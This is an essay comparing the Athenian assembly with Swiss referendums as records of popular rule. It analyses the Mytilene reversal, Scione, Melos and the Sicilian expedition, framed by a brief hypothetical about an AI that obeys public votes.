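# The Athenian assembly and Swiss direct democracy as records of popular rule

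## How Athens and Switzerland let citizens decide

Direct democracy is government in which citizens vote on policies themselves instead of leaving every decision to representatives. The two fullest records of it come from ancient Athens and modern Switzerland. In Athens, the assembly (*ekklesia*), a mass meeting of citizens, decided on war, money, treaties and much else from 508 to 322 BC, with two short interruptions when oligarchs seized power. Swiss voters have decided constitutional changes since 1848, and later gained the right to challenge ordinary laws and propose constitutional amendments. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs reports in *The way to modern direct democracy in Switzerland* (2025) that more than a third of all national referendums have taken place in Switzerland.

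Both records bear on a question that nobody can yet test. If an AI could do almost anything feasible and carried out whatever the public voted for, what would the public order, and how consistently would it want the same thing? This hypothetical AI has no historical counterpart. Athenians depended on generals, rowers and officials, the Swiss depend on a parliament and a civil service, and any of those people could delay an order or botch it. Still, the two records preserve a long series of choices by ordinary people who knew that their votes would have consequences.

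The word "democracy" may have originally referred to this kind of power. Ober (2017), in *The Meaning of Democracy in Classical Athens*, argues that the Greeks who coined *demokratia* meant the people's capacity to get things done, and that the sense of a poor majority dominating the rich came from democracy's enemies. His evidence is how the Greeks formed their other names for regimes. If he is right, an obedient AI would increase the capacity that the word first named.

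### Three charges against direct rule

Critics have long called popular rule impulsive, unstable, and vulnerable to demagogues. Each charge needs a definition precise enough that some cases could fail to meet it.

A decision is impulsive if the same voters would soon reject it without learning any new facts. A vote to punish someone is impulsive if the voters wish it undone the next day, knowing only what they knew before. If voters turn against a war after a lost battle, that alone doesn't make their original vote impulsive, because the defeat gave them new information.

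Demagoguery is winning a vote by flattery, fear or falsehood. The word "demagogue" literally meant a leader of the people, but the hostile sense came to dominate. To establish a case, a historian has to show that a speaker used those means and that they changed the result. The second is much harder to show. Because a true warning also frightens people, an appeal to fear counts here only when it took the place of an accurate account of the danger.

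Instability can mean frequent reversals of policy or danger to the system of government itself, and either can occur without the other. A public might change a tax every year without harm, or vote once, after calm debate, to hand all power to a few men.

A decision can pass all three tests and still be unjust, because a majority may steadily want something cruel for a century, even after honest argument.

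### The Athenian assembly

The most detailed ancient description of how Athenian democracy worked is the *Constitution of the Athenians*, by Aristotle or one of his pupils. It describes the system of the later fourth century BC, but most of the notorious decisions date from the fifth. Hansen (1977) concedes in *How Did the Athenian Ecclesia Vote?* that scholars know almost nothing directly about how fifth-century meetings voted, so some of what follows infers earlier practice from later evidence. The system certainly changed in one major way after 403 BC, when the Athenians ranked standing laws above the assembly's own decrees.

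Any adult male citizen could attend the assembly, whatever his property. From 451 BC citizenship required an Athenian mother as well as an Athenian father. When a young man turned eighteen, the members of his deme, the local district, voted under oath on whether he was old enough and freeborn. If they decided that he was not free, he could appeal to a court, but if he lost, the state sold him into slavery. Women, slaves and resident foreigners had no vote. Ober puts the population at perhaps 250,000, about a third of them slaves. He estimates that there were possibly more than 50,000 citizens around 431 BC and about 30,000 in the following century. On those figures, between an eighth and a fifth of residents could take part.

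A citizen could also lose the right for reasons that included owing money to the treasury, prostitution, beating his parents, throwing away his shield in battle and squandering an inheritance (Blackwell 2003, *Athenian Democracy*).

By Aristotle's time the assembly met forty times a year, four times in each of the ten periods of the official year. At the main meeting of each period, citizens reviewed the conduct of officials, the grain supply and the defence of the country, and could bring impeachments. At a second meeting, anyone who wished could present a petition. The other two meetings covered all remaining business, with at least nine items at each on Hansen's reading. In an emergency the assembly could meet at short notice. Blackwell cites an occasion when news of a military disaster arrived in the evening and the citizens gathered the next morning.

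Older historians guessed that 2,000 or 3,000 citizens attended the Athenian assembly on a normal day. Hansen (1976), in *How Many Athenians Attended the Ecclesia?*, revised that estimate upwards by measuring the Pnyx, the hillside where the assembly met. Allowing 0.4 square metres for each seated man, he calculated that the fifth-century site held at most 6,000. He also cited three fourth-century laws that required 6,000 voters for particular decisions, including granting citizenship to a foreigner. Athenians made such grants often and could ratify them at any ordinary meeting, so a crowd of that size must have been routine. Matsusaka (2025), in *Athens, Rome, and the Political Economy of Ancient Assemblies*, goes further and treats 6,000 as the quorum for most business, but the laws Hansen collected do not support this.

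Six thousand was about a fifth of the citizens in the fourth century, but only about an eighth of the larger body of 431 BC. The share attending may have been even lower in the war years that followed. In the fifth century officials drove loiterers out of the marketplace with a rope covered in red dye, and anyone it marked paid a fine. Hansen cautiously takes this as a sign that the authorities thought attendance too low. After 403 BC the Athenians paid citizens to attend instead, at first one obol, then two, then three, and by Aristotle's day a drachma (six obols) for an ordinary meeting and one and a half drachmas for a main one.

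The men who attended the assembly were not a representative sample of citizens. There was no absentee voting, and meetings began at dawn. Marathon lay 40 kilometres from the city and Sounion 77, by Matsusaka's figures, and only a sixth to a third of the population lived in Athens and its port. In Matsusaka's mathematical model, the assembly's decisions therefore drift towards what townspeople want, including war, since the city walls protected them while invaders burned the farms. Given the geography, it is hard to dispute that townspeople were over-represented. The evidence that they favoured war is weaker and comes chiefly from comedies and a pamphlet by an opponent of democracy.

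This makes impulsiveness harder to test. If two meetings a few days apart reached opposite decisions, it might be partly because different people attended.

A Council of 500, chosen by lot each year with fifty men from each of the ten tribes, prepared the assembly's business. Each tribe's fifty councillors took a turn as the presiding committee (*prytaneis*) for a tenth of the year, calling the meetings and posting the programme a few days ahead. Their chairman, also picked by lot, held the post for one night and one day and could never hold it again. From about 380 BC a separate board of nine councillors ran the meeting itself. According to Aristotle, the assembly could not vote on anything that the council had not first considered, and a man who carried such a motion could be prosecuted. The council's control was still limited, because citizens could propose amendments from the floor.

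A meeting opened with a sacrifice, a prayer and a curse on anyone who might mislead the people. A herald then asked who wished to speak, and any citizen could come forward, but the audience did not always hear him out. In a passage of Plato that Blackwell cites, Socrates says that when the subject was shipbuilding, the assembly would laugh at a speaker who was not a shipwright and shout him down until he gave up or the archers removed him. He says that on the government of the city, it would hear a smith or a shoemaker as readily as a rich man of good family. The assembly therefore did not demand expertise on general policy, where a persuasive amateur could do the most damage.

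Citizens voted by raising their hands, first those in favour and then those against, and the presiding officials judged by eye which side had more. Scholars used to assume an exact count. Hansen argues against this partly because counting would have taken too long. A meeting might need twenty-five votes, and counting some 6,000 hands would take at least a quarter of an hour each time, for a total of five to ten hours. He also observes that exact totals survive for jury verdicts, while the surviving speeches mention hundreds of assembly decrees and give no credible figure for any of them. Rhodes (1981), in *Notes on Voting in Athens*, accepted the argument. Voting by raised hands let every man see how his neighbours voted, and without exact totals historians can seldom tell whether a famous decree passed narrowly or by a landslide.

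The popular courts, by contrast, voted by secret ballot with an exact count. Their juries usually numbered 201 or 501 citizens over the age of thirty, selected by lot. According to Schwartzberg, Athenians generally kept precise counting for decisions in which each man's independent judgement mattered most. The courts could punish officials after an audit of their year in office, and they heard appeals against the council's penalties. They also tried the *graphe paranomon*, a suit against the proposer of a decree that allegedly conflicted with the laws. Such a suit suspended the decree until the jury ruled.

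### The Swiss votes

An elected parliament of two chambers and an executive, the Federal Council, do most of the governing in Switzerland, but citizens intervene at fixed points. All Swiss over eighteen may vote unless they lack legal capacity, though women gained the federal vote only in 1971. Swissinfo's *How Swiss direct democracy works* describes three kinds of vote under the present rules.

| Vote | Introduced | What brings it about | Majority needed |
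|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory referendum | 1848 | Parliament amends the constitution, or approves entry into a body such as the EU or NATO | Voters and cantons |
| Optional referendum | 1874 | 50,000 citizens sign within 100 days against a law that parliament has passed | Voters only |
| Popular initiative | 1891 | 100,000 citizens sign within 18 months for a constitutional amendment | Voters and cantons |

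Every amendment to the Swiss constitution since 1848 has had to win a popular vote, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2025). A separate history from the department says the 1848 constitution contained no referendum at all, but that is true only of referendums on ordinary laws.

The mandatory referendum also applies in some emergencies. Under Article 140 of the Swiss constitution (1999), an emergency measure that has no constitutional basis and is to last more than a year must be put to a vote of the people and the cantons within a year of its passage. Parliament can therefore act before the public votes, whereas in Athens citizens met in an emergency to decide immediately what to do.

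The Swiss optional referendum lets citizens stop a law but not write one. Either 50,000 voters or eight cantons can demand it. Since 1921 citizens have also been able to force votes on certain treaties.

A double majority requires a proposal to win most of the votes both nationwide and in most of the 26 cantons, the member states of the federation. This gives small cantons more weight. In 2013 an amendment on family policy won 54.3% of the vote but failed because too few cantons approved it. Maternity leave passed in 2004 even though most cantons voted against it, because it was an ordinary law and needed only a majority of voters.

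The popular initiative comes closest to a direct order from the public, but it is slow. *Popular initiative*, a page on the government's citizen guide ch.ch, describes the steps. A committee of seven to 27 voters writes a text and registers it with the Federal Chancellery, the government's administrative office. Parliament can declare the text invalid if it deals with more than one subject or breaches binding international law, such as the bans on torture and slavery. Once the official gazette has published the text, the committee has eighteen months to collect the required signatures, which local authorities check against the electoral roll. The Federal Council and parliament then deliberate, sometimes for years. A valid initiative must go to a vote unless the committee withdraws it.

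During that time parliament may draft a counter-proposal. A direct counter-proposal is a rival constitutional article. If the committee does not withdraw its initiative, both texts go on the ballot, and since 1987 voters have been able to approve both and mark which they prefer if both pass. An indirect counter-proposal is an ordinary law that meets some of the committee's demands. It takes effect if the committee withdraws the initiative or the voters reject it, provided the law survives any referendum. Both kinds offer a middle option to people who dislike the status quo but find the initiative too drastic.

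Switzerland holds voting days about four times a year. The Federal Council must announce each date at least four months ahead, and ballot papers and information booklets reach homes three to four weeks before the vote, according to Swissinfo. Postal voting began in the late 1970s, and federal law has provided for it since 1994. More than 90% of voters now vote by post or online. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, in *Direct Democracy* (2023), puts average turnout in recent decades at a little over 40% of eligible voters. That is roughly double the share of Athenian citizens who filled the Pnyx in the fourth century BC.

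### One day or several years

An Athenian could hear a proposal debated, see it amended and vote on it in a single day, alongside thousands of other citizens. Swiss voters decide at home and in secret, after opponents have had months or years to criticize the wording, which nobody can change at the last minute.

Two Swiss cantons, Glarus and Appenzell Innerrhoden, still hold open-air assemblies. Biancamaria Fontana, a historian of political thought, describes a meeting in Glarus in the University of Lausanne's *Athens in the Alps* (2026). About 5,000 people usually attend, and up to 12,000 when the business is controversial. They vote by holding up coloured cards, officials judge the majority by eye, and the law provides no way to contest the result. Unlike the Athenians, voters receive a detailed booklet weeks beforehand, which ran to about 200 pages in 2025. Fontana thinks the outcomes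 are harder to predict than those of ordinary Swiss votes, because people respond to the speakers instead of following parties or the press. She supports this with a handful of examples but no systematic comparison.

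## The Mytilene decision of 427 BC and its reversal

In 427 BC, the fifth year of a long war with Sparta, the Athenian assembly voted to kill every adult man in Mytilene, a city on the island of Lesbos, and to enslave the women and children. The next day the citizens met again and withdrew the order. The first vote is probably the best Athenian example of an impulsive decision.

Nearly all of the story comes from *The Mitylenian Debate*, by Thucydides, an Athenian general who wrote a history of the war. He gives one speech from each side, by Cleon and Diodotus. By his own account, he kept to the general sense of what speakers had said and supplied what the occasion seemed to require, so the words are partly his.

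### The revolt and the decree

Mytilene belonged to the alliance that Athens had turned into an empire, but unlike most members it had kept its independence, its walls and its own warships. In 428 BC it revolted and asked Sparta for help. *How to Address the Athenian Assembly* (Harris, 2013) describes the revolt, which the wealthier citizens seem to have started. An Athenian force moved against the city, and the Spartan fleet came too late. The common people received heavy armour only after Salaethus, the Spartan directing the defence, had given up hope of the fleet. They then refused to obey their officials and threatened to negotiate with the Athenians themselves unless they got a share of all the available grain. The government surrendered. Under the terms, Athens could do as it wished with the city, but Mytilene could send envoys to plead its case before the assembly.

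Paches, the Athenian commander, sent Salaethus and the leading rebels to Athens. The Athenians executed Salaethus at once, although he offered to get the Peloponnesians to lift their siege of Plataea, an Athenian ally. They then debated what to do with the other prisoners. They were angry that a privileged ally had revolted, and angrier still that a Peloponnesian fleet had dared to cross the Aegean in support, which they took as a sign that the revolt had been planned long before.

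Cleon, whom Thucydides calls the most violent man in Athens and the most powerful with the common people, proposed the motion to kill all the men. *Victualling a Trireme* (Maguire, 2023) cites the historian Donald Kagan's figure of some ten thousand men condemned. Diodotus, who is otherwise unknown, spoke strongly against the motion at that first meeting, so the citizens had heard the opposing case before they voted for the massacre. A trireme, a warship with 170 rowers, left with the order for Paches.

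### Putting the question again

By the next day many Athenians thought it monstrous to destroy a whole city for the crime of some of its people. The Mytilenian envoys noticed the change and, with their Athenian supporters, asked the authorities to put the question to the people again. According to the 1919 translation of Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War*, the officials agreed more readily because they could see that most citizens wanted a chance to reconsider. Thucydides doesn't identify these officials, but the presiding committee, which called the assembly's meetings, was probably involved.

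It is unclear whether holding the second vote broke the law. Dover (1955), in *Anapsephisis in Fifth-Century Athens*, coined the noun *anapsephisis* for a second vote on an issue the people have already decided, whether in the same terms or as a motion to cancel the first decree. He cites an inscription showing that the corresponding Greek verb was a recognised procedural term, but this does not establish that the procedure was legal. In Richard Crawley's 1914 translation of Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War*, the general Nicias, asking in 415 BC for a second vote on Sicily, tells the presiding officer not to fear breaking the law, because the officer has so many supporters.

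Cleon's speech in the second Mytilene debate suggests that the assembly could legally reopen a decision. Calling the debate illegal would have helped his case, but in Thucydides's version he never claims that a rule forbade it. He instead praises laws that never change and accuses his opponents of vanity or corruption. *The Concepts of Demos, Ekklesia, and Dikasterion in Classical Athens* (Hansen 2010) cites Mytilene as an attested case of one meeting cancelling another's decree. Perhaps the law protected only certain measures. *Athenian Democracy and Legal Change* (Schwartzberg 2004) finds that the Athenians prized their freedom to change their laws, yet sometimes added clauses that made a measure unalterable. The decree on Sicily may have had such a clause, which would reconcile the two episodes, but this is only a guess.

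Even a lawful second vote could be risky for the officials who allowed it. Canevaro (2018), in *Majority rule vs. consensus*, observes that in the fourth century BC, presiding officials who misjudged what a meeting wanted would have been vulnerable at their audit. The officials of 427 BC probably ran a similar risk, though the public mood protected them. As far as anyone knows, the Mytilenians had no right to a second hearing, and more timid officials could have let the decree stand.

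### Cleon's case for the massacre

Cleon argued that a democracy cannot run an empire, because citizens who live without fear of one another wrongly assume they have nothing to fear from their allies. He said the allies were unwilling subjects who obeyed Athens only because it was strong, so they would take any concession as weakness. In his view the city needed constancy, and was better off with bad laws that never changed than with good laws that had no authority. He added that delay helped the guilty, since the injured party's anger faded, and that punishment was best when it followed closely on the wrong.

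He then attacked his audience. He complained that they came to hear speeches as they would go to see a show, and that they judged whether a plan was practicable by how cleverly its proposer spoke. He said that anyone who now argued for the other side must either be showing off or have taken a bribe.

Cleon insisted that nobody had oppressed Mytilene or forced it to revolt. He said the common people had joined the aristocrats and deserved the same punishment. If Athens punished allies who rebelled by choice no more harshly than those the enemy had forced to rebel, he argued, every ally would revolt on the slightest pretext, since it could win its freedom without risking severe punishment.

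McDonagh (2013), in *Thucydides' Mytilenean Debate*, notes that Cleon's attack on clever speaking makes heavy use of antithesis and balanced phrases, the kind of display that Cleon condemned. Mader, in *Demagogic Style and Historical Method*, argues that Cleon also uses the standards by which Thucydides defends his own history, contrasting the pleasure of listening to a contest with rigorous enquiry into the truth. Cleon could still be right about the audience despite his hypocrisy, and if Thucydides gave his own standards to a man he disliked, he may well have thought so.

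The argument for constancy depends on what Cleon meant by "laws". The order against Mytilene was a day-old decree, and McDonagh accuses him of passing it off as law. Harris suggests, more charitably, that Cleon meant the general rule that allies had no right to revolt. Athens had already enforced that rule against Naxos, Thasos, Euboea and Miletus. Changing course also had drawbacks, and Schwartzberg argues that the readiness to innovate that others envied made Athens a difficult ally. But none of this justifies killing everyone, since Athens could uphold a rule against revolt by punishing the leaders.

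Cleon weakened his case for deterrence by admitting that the fate of earlier rebels had not deterred Mytilene. He could have replied that only a harsher penalty would deter future revolts, but he offered no evidence that it would.

At least in this speech, Cleon is a less obvious demagogue than his reputation implies, because he insulted the citizens instead of flattering them. But he did appeal to their anger by asking them to recall how they had felt when Mytilene wronged them, and his claim that all the Mytilenians had attacked Athens alike ignored the part that the common people played in the surrender. It is harder to show that he changed the result of either vote. Thucydides records no speeches from the first meeting and describes the citizens as furious, so they might have passed the decree without much help from Cleon, and he lost the vote at the second meeting.

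### Diodotus and the argument from interest

Diodotus began by defending the second debate. He argued that haste and passion are the two things most opposed to good counsel, and that people can deal with an uncertain future only by talking about it. Accusations of bribery did particular harm, he said, because citizens ignored even good advice from a speaker they suspected. An honest adviser then had to lie to be believed, just as a dishonest one did.

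Diodotus also pointed out that when a decision ended in disaster, the voters punished the speaker who had advised it and excused themselves for following the advice. He told them they would judge more calmly if both suffered equally. The problem was worse than he admitted, because the Mytileneans, who had the most to lose, lived about 340 kilometres away and had no vote.

Diodotus judged the decree only by whether it would serve Athens. He refused to argue about guilt because, he said, the assembly was not a court. He claimed that states had gradually extended the death penalty to more offences, but people still committed them because hope and greed led them to expect success. Cities were even more reckless than individuals, he argued, because they gambled for freedom or empire and because each man in a crowd irrationally exaggerated his own strength.

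The penalty would, however, affect how a revolt ended. As things stood, a rebel city that saw it was losing could come to terms while it could still pay Athens's costs and future tribute. If its people expected to be killed no matter when they surrendered, they would hold out to the end. Athens would then pay for a long siege and capture a ruined city.

Finally, he claimed that the common people in every allied city favoured Athens. If the Athenians killed the common people of Mytilene, who had handed over the city, oligarchs elsewhere would have the support of their own people in the next revolt. Even if the common people were guilty, he said, Athens should pretend not to notice. He proposed that the Athenians calmly try the men whom Paches had sent and leave everyone else alone.

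Diodotus's point about surrender is the best in either speech. It assumes only that people under siege compare the consequences of giving up and fighting on, not that the allies are loyal or the Athenians kind. His general attack on deterrence is weaker, because some people breaking the law despite the death penalty doesn't show that it deters nobody.

Diodotus's claim that the common people were friendly to Athens is also doubtful. They had turned on their government over food, and McDonagh suspects that they would have supported the revolt if they had received the grain. Harris replies that Thucydides's narrative doesn't contradict Diodotus, because it places the main responsibility for starting the revolt on about a thousand men. Both may be right, since people who had no part in planning the revolt could still have disliked Athens.

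Although Diodotus was trying to save ten thousand lives, he told the citizens not to be swayed by pity. *The Mytilene Debate* (2002) sets out the scholarly dispute over this choice. Michael Leff considers the speech as deceptive as Cleon's, but thinks Diodotus may have been a decent man who could no longer appeal to decency in so poisoned a debate. Kitto thinks Diodotus may have felt pity but judged that the occasion called for reason. *The Mytilene Debate* also defends him, arguing that Greeks saw nothing improper in a city pursuing its own interests abroad, and that he had to rebut the charge that only soft-hearted men wanted a second vote. Harris adds that Diodotus did make one argument from justice when he warned the Athenians that they would be wronging their benefactors.

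Diodotus had just said that good advisers must lie to be believed, so it is reasonable to suspect him of hiding his motives. Arguing from Athenian interest was still a sensible tactic. Men who already pitied the Mytilenians needed no persuading, so he had to win over those who still wanted revenge, or who were afraid of looking weak in front of neighbours who could see them raise their hands. His argument let them justify a vote for mercy as prudent.

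### A nearly equal vote

The show of hands was almost equal, but Diodotus's motion passed. Such a close vote may have been rare. Canevaro collected 43 decrees from Greek political assemblies that give voting figures, and only four record any votes against. In those four, at least about 85% of the voters were in favour. Most of the decrees come from other cities and later periods, and the voters used secret ballots, so the figures are a poor guide to how fifth-century Athenians divided on a show of hands. Rhodes infers from ancient references to repeated votes that citizens could dispute a declared result, but Thucydides mentions no challenge to this one.

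The closeness of the second vote makes it harder to call the assembly impulsive. Some citizens probably did change their minds overnight with no new information. A somewhat different crowd may also have attended, which could have changed the result of so close a vote. But nearly half of those present still opposed Diodotus after a night's sleep, widespread public regret and a full argument against the massacre, so their support for it was not just a passing impulse.

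### The second ship

The first trireme had a head start of about a day and a night. Maguire estimates that the trip from Athens to Lesbos usually took around three days. Crews normally landed each evening to buy food, eat and sleep, and the men on this ship were in no hurry to deliver such a horrible order.

The Mytilenian envoys gave the second crew wine and barley and promised them great rewards if they arrived in time. The rowers ate barley kneaded with oil and wine as they rowed, and took turns sleeping. They met no contrary wind, but the first ship still got there before them. Paches had just read the decree and was preparing to carry it out when the second ship came into port and stopped him.

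Thucydides doesn't say how long either voyage took. According to Princeton University, the second crew covered the distance in just over a day, averaging 7.5 knots (about 14 kilometres an hour). Trials with a modern replica indicate that to reach even 7 knots, all 170 rowers would have to sustain about 62 watts each, comparable to steady cycling. Since the crew slept in shifts, a slower voyage is more likely. If the first ship took the ordinary three days, the second had about two, and could have caught up by averaging just under 4 knots without stopping.

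Prospect's *The time a second referendum saved thousands of lives* (2018) uses the episode to recommend second referendums. The Mytilenians needed the second vote, but their rescue also depended on a calm sea, a first crew reluctant to deliver the order, and envoys who could pay for speed. The Athenians regretted their decision overnight and the order took days to arrive, yet the rescue barely succeeded.

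### What the Athenians did not reverse

The second vote did not save the more than a thousand men whom Paches had sent to Athens as leaders of the revolt. Diodotus had asked for a calm trial, but the Athenians put them to death on Cleon's motion, and Thucydides mentions no trial.

The Athenians also demolished Mytilene's walls, took its ships and seized the towns it controlled on the mainland. They divided the land of Lesbos, except for Methymna's territory, into 3,000 allotments, reserving 300 for the gods and distributing 2,700 by lot to Athenians. The Lesbians went on farming the land and paid a rent of two minae (200 drachmas) a year for each allotment, which would have brought the Athenian holders a total of 540,000 drachmas a year. This income was consistent with Diodotus's argument that living subjects were worth more than dead ones. Thucydides does not report that the Athenians regretted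 any of these measures.

States that were not democracies also carried out mass killings after a surrender. When Plataea fell in the same year, the Spartans asked each captured man whether he had done Sparta or its allies any service in the war. According to Thucydides, they killed everyone who answered no, including at least 200 Plataeans and 25 Athenians.

### Scione and Melos

Four years after sparing Mytilene, the Athenians passed a similar sentence on Scione, a city in northern Greece, and carried it out. Scione had revolted in 423 BC, two days after Athens and Sparta agreed to a truce. The Athenians refused to submit the dispute to arbitration. Thucydides writes that they were enraged that even people within reach of their navy now dared to revolt, relying on Sparta's strength on land. Cleon proposed destroying the city and executing its citizens, and the Athenians immediately voted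 to do so.

This time no one raced to stop the killing. According to History of War's *Siege of Scione*, the Athenians sent fifty ships and more than 2,600 soldiers, and surrounded the city with siege walls by the end of the summer. Scione held out until 421 BC. *The Massacre of Scione During the Peloponnesian War Truce* (Hansley, 2019) recounts how the Athenians then massacred the men, sold the women and children into slavery and gave the land to refugees from Plataea.

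The citizens thus had about two years to change their minds, and Thucydides records no attempt to reopen the question. Cleon died in battle in 422 BC, so he was not there to hold them to it at the end. Even if they passed the decree quickly, it is a poor example of impulsiveness, because they did not revoke it. They seem to have still wanted the massacre, or at least not to have minded it enough to stop it.

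Cleon and Diodotus could each have cited Scione as proof. Cleon could have blamed its revolt on the mercy shown to Mytilene, while Diodotus could have pointed out that the city fought on for two years under sentence of death. One siege isn't enough to show who was right, especially since Scione had Peloponnesian soldiers inside its walls for part of the time.

The Mytilenians had an obvious advantage over the people of Scione because their terms of surrender had let them send envoys to Athens, who could find allies there and act as soon as opinion shifted. Scione was still fighting, and Thucydides mentions nobody in Athens who spoke for it.

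In 416 BC the Athenians also massacred the men of Melos, an Aegean island that had refused to join their empire. Thucydides presents no assembly debate about Melos, but he does present a negotiation in which Athenian envoys tell the island's leaders to set justice aside and discuss what is expedient, arguing that an independent Melos makes Athens look weak. As McDonagh points out, Diodotus had used the same kind of reasoning to save Mytilene. It could protect a defeated people only while the Athenians thought them more useful alive.

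## The Sicilian expedition of 415 BC

In the winter that Melos fell, the Athenians began to consider a much larger war. The next spring they voted to send a fleet to Sicily, and within two and a half years they had lost both that fleet and a second one sent to help it. The citizens were not especially hasty, though critics of democracy have used the expedition ever since as an example of a crowd voting for its own ruin. The Athenians sent envoys to check the facts before they voted, and they heard a strong case against the war from one of the generals they had chosen to lead it.

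### Segesta's appeal

Segesta (also spelled Egesta), a city in western Sicily, was fighting its neighbour Selinus over marriage rights and a piece of disputed land. Selinus had the support of Syracuse, the most powerful Greek city on the island. Segesta was in trouble, and its envoys reminded the Athenians of an old alliance. They said that Syracuse had already emptied Leontini, another Athenian ally, and would take the rest of Sicily if nobody stopped it. The Syracusans, like the Spartans, were Dorian Greeks, and the envoys warned that Syracuse might one day help Sparta destroy the Athenian empire. Segesta also offered to pay for the war.

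The Athenians heard these arguments at several meetings before voting only to send their own envoys to find out whether the money existed and how the war was going. It was a sensible precaution, but the Segestans had prepared for it. They took the envoys to the temple of Aphrodite at Eryx and showed them silver bowls, ladles and censers that looked far more valuable than they were. Private hosts also gave dinners for the ships' crews. They had collected all the gold and silver cups in Segesta and borrowed more from nearby towns, and each host passed off much the same set as his own. The crews went home talking about Segesta's wealth.

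The envoys returned in the spring of 415 BC with sixty talents of silver, a month's pay for sixty ships, and reported that Segesta had plenty more. The assembly voted to send sixty ships under three generals, Nicias, Alcibiades and Lamachus. The generals were to help Segesta, restore Leontini if the war went well, and settle everything else in Sicily as they thought best for Athens. The last instruction allowed for conquest, which Thucydides says was the real aim.

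Parts of the decrees survive on stone. The fragments translated in Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decrees relating to the Sicilian expedition* mention sixty ships, a tax on capital and a meeting to be held within ten days. The citizens also seem to have considered whether to appoint a single general, but the text is too broken to show what they decided.

The Athenians learned only after the fleet had reached Italy that Segesta could in fact produce just thirty talents. Three ships sent ahead to the city brought back the news.

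### The meeting on the fifth day

On the fifth day after the first vote, according to Thucydides, the assembly met again to decide how to equip the ships quickly and whether the generals needed anything else. Nicias, who had not wanted the command, used the meeting to ask whether Athens should go at all.

In *The Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides gives two speeches by Nicias and one by Alcibiades. Nicias began with the enemies Athens already had. The six-year-old peace with Sparta existed mostly in name, and he predicted that the Spartans would attack as soon as Athens suffered a serious defeat. Some subject cities in northern Greece had been in revolt for years. He argued that Sicily was so distant and populous that Athens could hardly govern it even after a victory, and that the Segestans had every reason to lie, since they risked nothing themselves.

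Nicias then attacked Alcibiades without naming him, warning against a young man who kept expensive racehorses and hoped to profit from the command. Smith (2009), in *Alcibiades, Athens, and the Tyranny of Sicily (Thuc. 6.16)*, considers this the most pressing difficulty Nicias raised. The attack also helped Alcibiades, who could now answer a personal charge as well as a military argument.

Alcibiades replied that his seven chariots at Olympia had made Athens look strong, and that his diplomacy had forced Sparta to risk everything on a single battle. He described the Sicilian cities as mixed crowds with no loyalty to their homeland, who would come over to Athens one by one. He said the navy would let the Athenians stay if they succeeded and leave if they did not. He argued that an empire could not choose where to stop expanding, because a city that stopped ruling others risked being ruled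 itself.

Much of what Alcibiades predicted was wrong. Messina and Camarina refused to join the Athenians when they arrived, and Catana joined them only after soldiers had broken in through a badly built gate. The navy did not get the army home. It is unclear whether Alcibiades believed what he said, but Thucydides says that he wanted the command for wealth and glory, which gave him a motive to exaggerate.

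It is also hard to show that Alcibiades changed the result. The assembly had voted for the expedition days before his speech, and most of the other speakers at the second meeting supported it too. The Segestans are more likely to have won a vote by lying, because the first decree sent exactly as many ships as the money they had brought was meant to pay for.

### How Nicias enlarged the expedition

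Nicias saw that he could not talk the Athenians out of the war, so he tried to frighten them with how large a force it would need. In his second speech he said that seven Sicilian cities were as well armed as Athens, had many horses and grew their own grain. Athens would need a large army, archers, slingers, overwhelming strength at sea, grain ships and even bakers. For four months in winter, even a messenger would struggle to get from Sicily to Athens. He warned that Segesta's money existed mainly in talk, and offered to give up his command to anyone who disagreed.

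Nicias hoped that his demands for a large force would discourage the Athenians or, failing that, ensure that he sailed with a strong one. Instead, the citizens became keener. The best objection to the expedition had been its danger, and they took his demands as good advice on how to make it safe. The older men thought that so large a force would either conquer Sicily or at least come to no harm. Younger men wanted to see distant places, and the poor expected wages now and an empire that would pay them for ever.

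One man then told Nicias to stop making excuses and say what he needed. Nicias reluctantly answered that he would prefer to consult his colleagues, but that the expedition would need at least a hundred triremes and 5,000 heavy infantry. The assembly at once gave the generals full powers to decide the size of the force. Thucydides records no separate vote on whether to cancel the expedition, though Nicias had asked for one.

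Thucydides reports that a few citizens disliked the plan but kept quiet because they feared that raising their hands against it would make them look disloyal. Nicias had anticipated this in his first speech, when he urged the older men not to let the supporters of Alcibiades sitting beside them shame them into voting for war.

Thucydides was in exile at the time and could not have seen who kept his hand down. If the silent opponents were as few as he says, a secret ballot would probably have produced the same decision. Their silence may have done more harm in the debate than in the vote. As far as he records, nobody pointed out that Nicias was recommending a force he did not want to send, or asked what Athens would lose if even that force failed.

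The fleet that sailed was very close to the one Nicias had described on the spot.

| Stage | Ships | Heavy infantry |
|---|---|---|
| First vote, spring 415 BC | 60 | No figure recorded |
| Nicias's minimum at the second meeting | 100 triremes, plus allied ships | 5,000 |
| Force that sailed in the summer | 134 triremes, 100 of them Athenian, and two smaller ships | 5,100 |
| Reinforcement that arrived in 413 BC | About 73 | Nearly 5,000 |

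Of the first 5,100 infantry, 1,500 were Athenians from the regular military rolls and 700 were poorer citizens serving as marines. The rest came from allied and subject cities or fought for pay. The generals also took 480 archers and 700 slingers, but only thirty horses, although Nicias had named cavalry as the enemy's chief advantage. Syracuse put 1,200 horsemen into the first battle. The Athenians won, but the cavalry kept them from pursuing the beaten infantry far.

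### The herms and the recall of Alcibiades

While the Athenians were preparing the fleet, someone damaged the faces of most of the city's herms, square stone images of the god Hermes that stood in doorways, in a single night. Many citizens took this as a bad omen for the voyage and as part of a plot against the democracy. The assembly offered rewards and promised immunity to anyone, citizen, foreigner or slave, who reported an act of impiety.

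Informers accused Alcibiades of taking part in private houses in mock versions of the Mysteries, which were secret religious rites. He denied it and asked to be tried before he sailed, arguing that it was unwise to send out an army under a commander facing such a charge. His enemies feared that the soldiers would support him, so they had other speakers propose that he leave now and stand trial later. The assembly agreed.

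In the months that followed, the Athenians imprisoned respectable citizens on the word of disreputable informers. One prisoner confessed in return for immunity and named others. Thucydides says nobody ever established whether the confession was true, but the Athenians executed all the men named in it whom they could catch. They then sent a state ship to Sicily to bring Alcibiades home. He slipped away in southern Italy, and the Athenians condemned him to death in his absence.

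On his way out of Sicily, Alcibiades betrayed an Athenian plan to take Messina. He then went over to Sparta and urged the Spartans to fortify Decelea, about 20 kilometres from Athens. The Athenians had adopted the war he argued for, then removed him from command, and their enemies gained his advice. Their response to the accusations came closer to panic than their vote for the expedition did. They acted on testimony they had barely examined, and men died before anyone could reconsider.

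### The second fleet

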